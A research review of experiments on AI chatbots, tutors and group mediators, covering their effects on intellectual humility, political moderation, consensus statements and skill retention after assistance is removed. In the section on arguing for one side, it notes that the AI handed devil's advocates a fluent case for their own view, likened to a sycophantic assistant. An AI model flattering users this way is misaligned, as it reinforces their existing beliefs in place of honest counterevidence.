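An average gain of 0.187 could mean that everyone changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot. The reliable change index addresses this by comparing each person's change with the change that measurement error alone might produce. The calculation begins with the error in a single score:

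standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.281

A change is the difference between two scores, both of which contain error, so its standard error is larger:

standard error of the difference = √2 × 0.281 ≈ 0.398

The index is the person's change divided by this number:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ 0.398

If nothing had really changed, an index beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. The threshold for a reliable improvement is therefore 1.96 × 0.398, or about 0.78 points. A person's score is the average of six answers, so passing the threshold takes at least five extra points in total. Someone who went from "slightly agree" to "agree" on five of the six statements would just pass.

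In the humility group, 14.5% of participants (29 people) passed the threshold, compared with 4.5% of the control group (9 people). The average gain was about a quarter of the threshold, so for most participants, nobody could tell from their individual scores whether the conversation had any effect. Some of them may still have changed, since an average over 200 people can reveal a shift too small to detect in one person. The dialogue also made the changes vary more between participants, which suggests that it affected some people much more than others.

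The index only guards against random error. A conversation that changes people's answers to the statements for some reason other than greater humility can push their scores past the threshold just as easily.

### Teaching what the questionnaire measures

Such a reason exists, because the ideas the AI taught and the statements people rated afterwards are nearly the same.

| What the AI had to teach | A statement participants then rated |
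|---|---|
| Awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" |
| Openness to opposing viewpoints | "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own" |
| Willingness to revise beliefs on strong evidence | "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence" |

After twelve minutes of explaining why these are good qualities, participants knew which answers looked best. The result after 14 days is evidence against a purely momentary wish to please, but people can easily remember for two weeks that it is admirable to admit one might be wrong. The control group doesn't rule out this explanation either, because its members discussed firefighters, which wouldn't have taught them what intellectual humility is. A third group that read a one-page explanation of the concept would have shown whether the questions added anything.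 Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they cannot say whether the stages or the Socratic questions produced the effect.

They measured no behaviour, arguing that someone who reacts politely to disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and that someone who looks for more information may be curious or anxious. They also argue that a single task could end up measuring social skill in one situation. This is a good objection to scoring manners, but it has less force against tasks with a correct answer. If agreeable people gave way to any evidence at all, the updating coefficient would show that they moved too far in response to weak evidence. Such tasks would also identify people who had started to doubt well-supported claims, a change the humility scale can count as an improvement.

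*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour by scoring what people write. Participants commented on posts about abortion, climate change and immigration. For some participants, GPT-4.1 judged each comment before it appeared, and a prompt encouraged them to think about how the comment could show more humility. The experiment indicates that prompts can make comments humbler without necessarily reducing how much people take part. But this gain occurred while the assistant was prompting people, and someone can easily add "I could be wrong" to a comment without feeling any less sure.

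### Opponents that listen

Arguing with someone who takes them seriously might also make people humbler, even without a lesson on humility. Hruschka and Appel tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants gave their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the federal budget deficit and aid to Ukraine. They then talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini about the issue on which their opinion was most extreme.

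The chatbot argued against participants in three different styles. A blunt version avoided any sign of openness. A receptive version hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided flat contradiction. A listening version did the same and also ended its messages with questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

The listening chatbot raised participants' humility about the issue by 0.26 standard deviations across the two experiments (interval 0.10 to 0.42). The questionnaire had four statements, including one about being open to new information that might change one's view. The conversation was about politics, not humility, so there is less concern than in Mahjabin and Baten's experiment that the chatbot taught participants how to answer the questionnaire. The result still relies on participants' ratings of themselves, given minutes after a pleasant exchange.

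Opinions also became less extreme, by about the same amount with either chatbot. Compared with the control group, the listening version reduced extremity by 0.27 standard deviations and the blunt version by 0.28. The counterarguments seem to have moderated people's opinions, while the listening affected how open they said they were, so measuring only opinions would have missed the difference between the chatbots. The two outcomes were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other).

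Hruschka and Appel also ran a small test of transfer. During the conversation, people copied the listening chatbot's manner and used more receptive language. In the second experiment, they then replied, with no delay, to an opinion that another participant had expressed on a different topic. Those who had talked to the listening chatbot wrote no more receptively than anyone else. They did say that they were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them (by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the blunt chatbot's group), but this was only a stated intention. The written reply was the only measure of what they actually did on a new topic.

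### Arguing for one side

Teachers often have students argue for a position they reject, hoping that finding the arguments will make them hold their own view less firmly. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5.1 in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with the AI, either for their own side or as devil's advocate, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Two weeks later, 350 people returned and did the same task on a new topic.

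Arguing for one's own side worked better than devil's advocacy, though the researchers had expected the opposite. It reduced the gap between how people viewed those who agreed with them and those who disagreed by 0.21 standard deviations more, and moved their opinions 0.20 further towards the other side.

The side the AI argued probably explains this result. It gave opposing arguments to participants who defended their own view, but when participants played devil's advocate, it defended the view they really held. An exercise meant to unsettle people therefore gave them a fluent case for what they already believed, much as a sycophantic assistant does. Devil's advocates who faced the AI reported less understanding of the other side than those who wrote the essay alone (by 0.53 standard deviations), though the essay groups were small. About 17% of the devil's advocates did not argue against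 the AI at all, which will have weakened any benefit.

The gains did not spread or last. Opinions on three issues that the conversation had not covered did not change. By the start of the second session, the gap between people's views of allies and opponents had widened again. That session covered a new topic, so the original effect may have faded or never extended beyond the first set of opponents.

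In one contrary result, people who played devil's advocate reported that their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose during the two weeks between sessions. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues suggest that people remembered their own arguments after forgetting the AI's replies. The idea is worth testing, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, the comparison group had only ten essay writers, and the change from the start of the study to the end was not significant. Even a solid result would be about how people regard their opponents, not how sure they are of their own views.

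### A chatbot that moves people to the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) built a chatbot explicitly to make people's views more moderate. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much support their country should give Ukraine, from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Walter excluded everyone who chose 4, "keep the current level of support". GPT-4o then had six minutes to move the others towards that answer, using one set of arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more.

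The chatbot reduced participants' average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 scale points compared with a control chatbot, although most people in both groups kept their original answer. The effect was still significant a month later in a follow-up survey, which about 70% of participants took part in. Walter disguised the survey as an unrelated study so that participants would not try to please the researcher. The effect is one of the more durable ones that an AI conversation has had on political opinion.

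It may not have made anyone more tolerant of uncertainty, because people can be completely certain that they want to "keep the current level of support". Walter asked participants how certain they were, and those who had talked to the depolarising chatbot ended up slightly less certain than the control group. They also said that they could better understand someone with an entirely different opinion. But the control chatbot was instructed to make participants feel validated and leave "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The difference in certainty may therefore come from the control group becoming more certain.

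A chatbot that tries to move users to the middle also ignores which answer the evidence supports. If the evidence on a factual question justifies 80% confidence, and one user starts at 20% and another at 80%, the chatbot brings both to 50%. By Walter's kind of measure, both have improved equally, since each began 30 points from the middle and ended there. But the second user started with the right answer and is now 30 points away from it, while the first has moved from 60 points away to 30. Each also heard only arguments for moving toward the middle. Policy questions involve values as well as facts, so they don't have a single correct answer in the same way, but the arguments about them still rest on factual claims that can be strong or weak.

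The effect may not have required conversation. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a human persuader and with a plain list of the same arguments. The list reduced distance from the midpoint at least as much as the chatbot, and the three did not differ significantly. This experiment had no untreated group, and because it again excluded people who began at the midpoint, some of the movement towards the middle would probably have happened anyway.

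Opinions can also become more moderate when the assistant supplies no counterarguments. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with a total of 5,000 people. A Socratic AI prompted users to set out the arguments supporting a position. This moderated extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health more than reflective writing or an AI that corrected grammar did. People who try to justify a view may discover how little they know about it, but this would make them more tolerant of uncertainty only if their confidence fell to match.

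### Questions first, answers later

An assistant that asks questions before it answers takes more of the user's time. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, measured this extra time in an experiment with 400 adults who were learning to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, participants received the correct answer, a general explanation, an explanation of their own mistake, or a Socratic chat in which the AI withheld the answer and asked smaller questions that led up to it.

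People in the Socratic group corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On harder versions of the practised problems, they later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations (p = 0.048), but they did no better on two problems that went beyond what they had practised. Their sessions took 13.3 minutes on average, while the others took about 7, so the extra time may explain part of their small advantage.

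The Socratic group found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups that read explanations, although Asher and colleagues had predicted that people would find the questioning a burden. The Socratic group also thought they had learned more, by 0.52 standard deviations, more than twice their measured advantage. Users' satisfaction with a questioning assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much it has taught them.

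That satisfaction may also depend on having a right answer to reach. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their errors reported less frustration. The tutor had the correct equation and could confirm when users reached it. On a disputed question, an assistant that guides users towards a predetermined conclusion is persuading them, while one without such a conclusion can't give them the same experience of reaching the right answer. Some users might be unsatisfied if they spent an hour answering good questions about a herbal supplement and ended up only 57% confident in their view.

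Users in other studies were less enthusiastic about being made to think. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people revised maths problems they had written with help from an AI. The AI either suggested changes directly or asked questions. Revision took about twice as long with questions (2.03 times, interval 1.26 to 3.26), but ratings of workload and enjoyment did not differ significantly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research on designs that interrupt users before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by having them consider why it might be wrong. These designs reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

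Withholding the assistant for a while is a simpler way to make people think first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Seven documents of varying reliability favoured different sides. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay, and a chatbot that had the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

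The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of their reliability, minus errors. The researchers also measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. The last column, calculated from the researchers' averages, shows how many arguments people gave for the side they favoured less.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Arguments for the less-favoured side, 30 minutes |
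|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 0.5 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 0.9 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 0.4 |

When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late wrote significantly less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments in total. Eight people in the late-access group first argued only against the offer, then added about two arguments for it that the chatbot had also mentioned. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents afterwards than people without AI. When people had only 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot late scored lowest of all.

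The gain in balance is real but small. People with late access still gave more than four arguments for their own side and fewer than one for the other. Counting arguments also has the same flaw as rewarding the midpoint, because a fair reading of the documents need not produce equal numbers. Nearly a third of this group said they had used the chatbot for confidence or reassurance, so some may have finished more certain than they began, but Zhi and colleagues did not measure how sure people were of their decision. They asked people to rate their own critical thinking, and these ratings hardly varied with access to the chatbot, which is another reason to be cautious about humility questionnaires.

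Guided questioning was also associated with better judgment in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study. Participants whose AI asked more guided questions were better at detecting fake news before they received any help (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose AI gave the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). The researchers did not assign these styles at random, so people who were already good at the task may have given the AI more to ask about, and people who were struggling may have received the answer sooner.

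In everyday use, the biggest drawback may be that people leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. Congestion on the providers' servers sometimes slowed the answers. Slower answers did not do detectably better in visitors' votes, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. These delays gave users nothing to do, so they show the harm from waiting without any benefit from thinking, but a dialogue made of questions still depends on people continuing to reply.

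Participants in most of these experiments were paid to finish, and Mahjabin and Baten's software kept people in each stage for four minutes. Students using Khanmigo, an AI tutor that responds with hints and questions, had more freedom. Asher and colleagues report that in a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, the median student used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

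## AI mediators in group deliberation

An AI can mediate between people who disagree, rather than question or argue with one user. Some systems write a statement that the whole group can accept. Others change how people phrase their messages or prepare for a discussion, without trying to change their positions. A group can reach agreement, or learn to argue politely, without any member getting better at judging how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

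### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Group members communicate only through the machine, which acts as a mediator.

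A group spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on people's preferences between statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that members will see.
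5. Members rank these drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and members rank those too.

If only first choices count, nearly identical drafts can split the vote. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age, and the model has written three similar statements in favour and one against. If each supporter prefers a different version, the statement against wins with two votes, while the others get one each. The researchers chose a voting rule that prevents this.

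*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay from the same project, reports that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The machine succeeds mainly by predicting what people will approve of.

### Approval and agreement

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, and they had no round of criticism in this comparison.

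Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, they also ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so they did not prefer the revised version only because they saw it later.

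The researchers measured agreement before and after the discussions:

group agreement = percentage on the larger side − percentage on the smaller side

Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after AI-mediated discussion. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first main sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in a separate sample of 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

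This index can't show whether people became more tolerant of uncertainty. Five people who each think a claim 57% likely might all choose "somewhat agree" and count as unanimous, just as five people who are certain of it would. Becoming undecided can raise or lower the index. In a group split four to one, the index rises from 60 to 80 points if the dissenter becomes neutral, but falls to 40 if one of the majority does.

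Participants' reports suggest that many accepted the wording of the final group statement without changing their minds. They said their view had not changed in 60% of discussions, yet in 67% they chose the group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought.

The team repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. But the assembly left out the stage at which experts normally present evidence, so participants had little information beyond what they already knew and what they read in the group statements.

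### Whether a consensus statement hides the disagreement

Suppose five people discuss the herbal supplement for colds. Three have read the favourable study and two the unfavourable one. All five might endorse the statement "The supplement may help some people, and more research would be useful." This is true, but it omits that the studies conflict and how strong each one is. The machine would not favour a more informative statement if it predicted that members would rank it lower.

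Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine does not check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The later essay adds that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, then merging their statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the result of each round, but each merger could also leave out a disagreement.

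Other critics question whether consensus should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not hold that deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, for the point that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of values should stay visible, partly because people may disagree about which facts matter.

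Participants may also have approved of the statements because a machine seemed impartial. According to the research group MINT, in *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of its design. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, which could have raised their ratings overall. But this can't explain why they preferred revisions that used their criticisms, since the machine wrote both versions.

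Defenders reply that a group statement can include the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues tested this by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism, so criticism gave dissenters more influence than their share of the group.

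This is good evidence that the machine does not ignore minorities, but weaker evidence that it preserves disagreement. A vague compromise and a clear account of two opposing views could fall at the same point on the line. The weights also reflect how many people hold a view, not how well the evidence supports it. If the two people who doubt the supplement have read the better study, even a weight of 0.36 may be too low for their view.

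An AI mediator's group statement need not express a single view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the related goal of meta-consensus, in which people share an understanding of why they disagree. A group discussing whether a supplement shortens colds could agree that one trial found shorter colds and another did not, and that members disagree about which trial was better run. Such a statement would leave the question open and show members what evidence might settle it. The Habermas Machine can produce statements like this, but its published results measure endorsement and agreement, not whether members could explain what divides them.

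Some tools focus on disagreement instead. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on statements and software groups people who voted similarly. The resulting map shows where opinions divide, but not which side has better evidence.

Group members may dismiss a minority view even when an AI passes it on. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI posted counterarguments of its own, junior members felt less marginalised and more satisfied. When it paraphrased their private views and mixed them with its own points to hide who had written them, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Senior members discounted the messages because they came from an AI,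 and the junior members felt ignored.

### Rewording messages in political arguments

An AI can also help people discuss a disagreement without trying to resolve it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with opponents. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternative versions of the message they were about to send, on every other turn. One version restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

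The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, which is willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out. That effect grew to about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned interventions. People who received the suggestions did not report a better conversation, though their gain in reciprocity was similar to their partners'.

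A conversation partner may feel understood without being understood, because GPT-3 may have written a message such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue" and the sender merely approved it. As the researchers had intended, the assistant caused no additional change in opinions on gun policy. They did not report whether people became less sure of those opinions. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no evidence that the assistant's effects had lasted.

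D'Alonzo and colleagues targeted humility more directly, with prompts that appeared before people posted a comment. They analyzed 355 people, who talked with bots instructed to be humble, neutral or arrogant. The system flagged neutral comments as well as arrogant ones, so 170 of the 175 people assigned to receive prompts got at least one. Those who got a prompt could then post their original comment, revise it or use the AI's suggestion.

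The researchers scored each comment −1 for arrogant, 0 for neutral or 1 for humble. The prompts raised people's average score by about 0.25, equivalent to one comment in four moving up a category. Self-reported humility did not change. The same classifier triggered the prompts and scored the final comments, so part of the gain may only reflect people learning to write comments that it would score higher, or posting wording that the same model had generated from another prompt.

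A comment can also count as humble without expressing doubt, if it states a conviction in the first person and without contempt, for example by adding "in my opinion". Of the 359 Reddit posts used to check the classifier, 54 did this, while only 8 acknowledged limits to the writer's knowledge or beliefs.

People also wrote more arrogantly among arrogant bots and more humbly among humble ones, and those who met arrogant bots rated their own humility slightly lower afterwards. How people express doubt in a group may depend as much on the other members as on an assistant.

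### Reflection before the discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, come closest to testing the effect on certainty, because they asked people directly how sure they were. They assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a neutral AI, answering similar questions in writing or watching an unrelated video. The AI helped those who talked to it examine what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The groups then talked for ten minutes without the AI.

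The table shows differences from the video group in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Talked to the AI | Answered written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the group discussion | +0.31* | +0.05 |
| Understanding of opponents' reasons, before discussion | +0.16* | 0.00 |
| Understanding of the policy, before discussion | −0.02 | −0.20* |
| Extremity of opinion, before discussion | +0.06 | +0.14* |
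| Certainty, before discussion | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Certainty, after discussion | +0.03 | −0.04 |

All rows except the first are based on participants' own ratings. Talking to the AI improved the discussions, especially in groups whose members disagreed, but had no detectable effect on how certain people were. After the discussion, the estimated difference in certainty was 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.23, so a large average change is unlikely. The advantage in understanding opponents was no longer statistically significant after the discussion.

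Of the participants who answered written questions, 41.7% admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the AI. Li, Qian and colleagues suggest this is because the written questions asked everyone what they didn't know, whereas the AI decided when to raise it. Although more of them admitted a gap, the people who answered in writing ended up with slightly more extreme opinions before the discussion, and their groups argued no better than those that had watched the video.

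The measure of discussion quality may also undervalue doubt. The AI model that had guided the reflection scored each message for reasons, respect and attempts to find common ground, and its scores correlated reasonably well with those of human raters (0.70). However, the scoring rules give no specific credit for recognising that the group lacks the facts to decide. One participant in a Medicaid discussion wrote, "I suppose I should actually read the law." That was a sensible response to an open question, but a group could score higher by offering confident reasons and a compromise.

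## What users can do after the assistant is removed

Most experiments so far measured people while they had an assistant or shortly after they had talked to one. Gains made under those conditions may not last, because the assistant weighs the evidence for them. A user who reads that the supplement has a 57% chance of working hasn't had to decide how much each study should count, make an estimate and then find out it was too high or too low. People learn to judge evidence through those steps, so a user who skips them may be no better prepared for the next pair of studies. They may even do worse than someone who worked through the same evidence alone, because that person has had more practice and kept up the habit of trying.

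### Forecasts made with an assistant

Forecasting research shows how large the gain can be while the tool is available. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Nobody could look up the answers because they were more than five weeks in the future. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo. For one group, the model's instructions drew on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. For the other, the instructions made the model overconfident and likely to ignore base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past. A control group used a weaker chatbot that was instructed not to forecast.

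Compared with the control group, forecasting errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one, and the difference between the assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 29% smaller with the overconfident one, and the difference was significant.

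The assistant designed to forecast badly still helped, which is surprising because wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy in the film experiments. It probably helped because many participants had no idea of the right order of magnitude. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December, its forecast was 46% too high, but its users' average error on that question was less than a tenth of the control group's. A person can benefit from a forecast of roughly the right size by copying it.

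The experiment did not test people without the assistant afterwards, and no later study seems to have had forecasters use an assistant and then forecast alone. A 2026 pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, scored AI-assisted forecasts against a real-money prediction market, but it examined whether people's own abilities determine how much they gain from AI.

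Smaller errors also don't show that participants were better at judging how confident to be. Schoenegger and colleagues asked for a single figure for each quantity, so a participant who was certain of 20,000 migrants and one who considered it a rough guess got the same score. They did ask for probabilities on three short questions before the main task, to gauge each person's forecasting skill. Asking similar questions after the assistant was removed would have shown whether participants had adopted any of its good practices, such as starting from base rates.

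### School mathematics with a chatbot or a tutor

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that tested nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey after removing the tool. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on closely matched problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a tutor based on the same model. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and required it to give hints without revealing the answer.

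The table adds the effects estimated in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the average scores of the classes without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about −3 to +2 percentage points for the tutor's effect on exam scores. The tutor's hints therefore prevented most or all of the loss, but little or none of the 36-point gain in practice remained after the tutor was removed.

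Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The evidence mostly suggests that the chatbot did not harm students by teaching them its mistakes, even though GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Students got many more practice problems wrong when the chatbot was prone to faulty logic on them, but they did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems.

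Despite the loss, students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done. The assistance left students with an inflated idea of what they could do alone, which is a second problem for anyone who wants to know when to trust their own judgment.

### Giving up sooner

In the first of Liu's 2026 experiments, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with the AI assistant GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without it. On those three, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Faulty answers from the assistant can't explain the difference, because its instructions included the correct solution to every mathematics problem.

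That comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. It removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, so more weak students remained in the AI group. A second, larger experiment screened everyone with a short test before the assistant appeared. People who had used AI then solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could have been chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% compared with 1%.

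The loss depended on what people asked for. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two kinds of user had done similarly well on the opening test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have been more interested in the problems. But the pattern matches the Turkish results, where the researchers controlled which students got hints.

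The control group probably did better because they had warmed up on the earlier problems, while the others had to start thinking for themselves just as the assistant was removed. Fifteen minutes with an assistant is unlikely to make adults forget how to subtract fractions. Liu suggests that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder. People who never work alone may also fail to learn what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either of these explanations, and because participants did the final problems immediately, the results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

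Participants could work out the answer to every fraction problem, so skipping one is withholding on an answerable question, which lowers the selective withholding index. Skipping a question looks much like saying "I don't know", so a researcher who only counted unanswered questions might mistake it for a gain in tolerance for uncertainty and conclude that removing the assistant had restored people's caution.

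### How far these results apply to uncertain evidence

Results from writing and coursework are similar. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which students who wrote essays with AI later remembered less of them. It also describes an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test given weeks later, which suggests that a loss can last. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept an advantage for a week, so the outcome varies across courses and ways of using AI.

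All of these tasks differ from weighing conflicting studies. A fraction problem has one right answer and a known procedure, and Liu's participants saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who have lost practice at fractions will soon notice, but they may never notice that they have lost practice at judging evidence, because disputed questions rarely come with solutions. That could make the damage harder to repair. But many people have had little practice at weighing studies, so they may have less to lose. The argument that skills weaken without practice applies to judging uncertain evidence as well as to mathematics, but the 17% fall in exam scores applies only to mathematics.

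*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* comes closer to the skill in question. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong, so the AI always argued for the correct verdict.

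Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants increasingly accepted fabricated news as real. They had therefore not become more doubtful in general, since that would have improved their accuracy on fake items.

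The study had no comparison group that judged the same news without AI. The later items may have been harder, or people may have put less effort into the end of a 40-minute session once the novelty had worn off. The judgments at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. Their accuracy fell by 6.8 points from the first session to the last, with an interval for the change of −15.3 to +1.7. This is compatible with a substantial loss or no change, but a large improvement from a month of correct, well-argued explanations is unlikely.

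### When assistance improved unaided judgment

People who have used an AI are not always worse off once it is removed. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical trainees in China to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. For half of the trainees, an AI outlined the suspicious spot in each case, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features such as the spot's volume and density. Everyone then diagnosed 30 new scans, some with AI and some without.

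Among trainees who diagnosed alone, those from the AI workshop were right 71.0% of the time and the others 67.8%, a modest but significant difference. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was also smaller, at 10.2 percentage points compared with 13.6 for the others. Much of that improvement could come from the extra correct diagnoses, since being right more often narrows the gap for an overconfident person even if their confidence stays the same. In the second experiment, trainees who used AI for the first 15 scans did better on the last 15, which they diagnosed alone, than trainees who had never used it.

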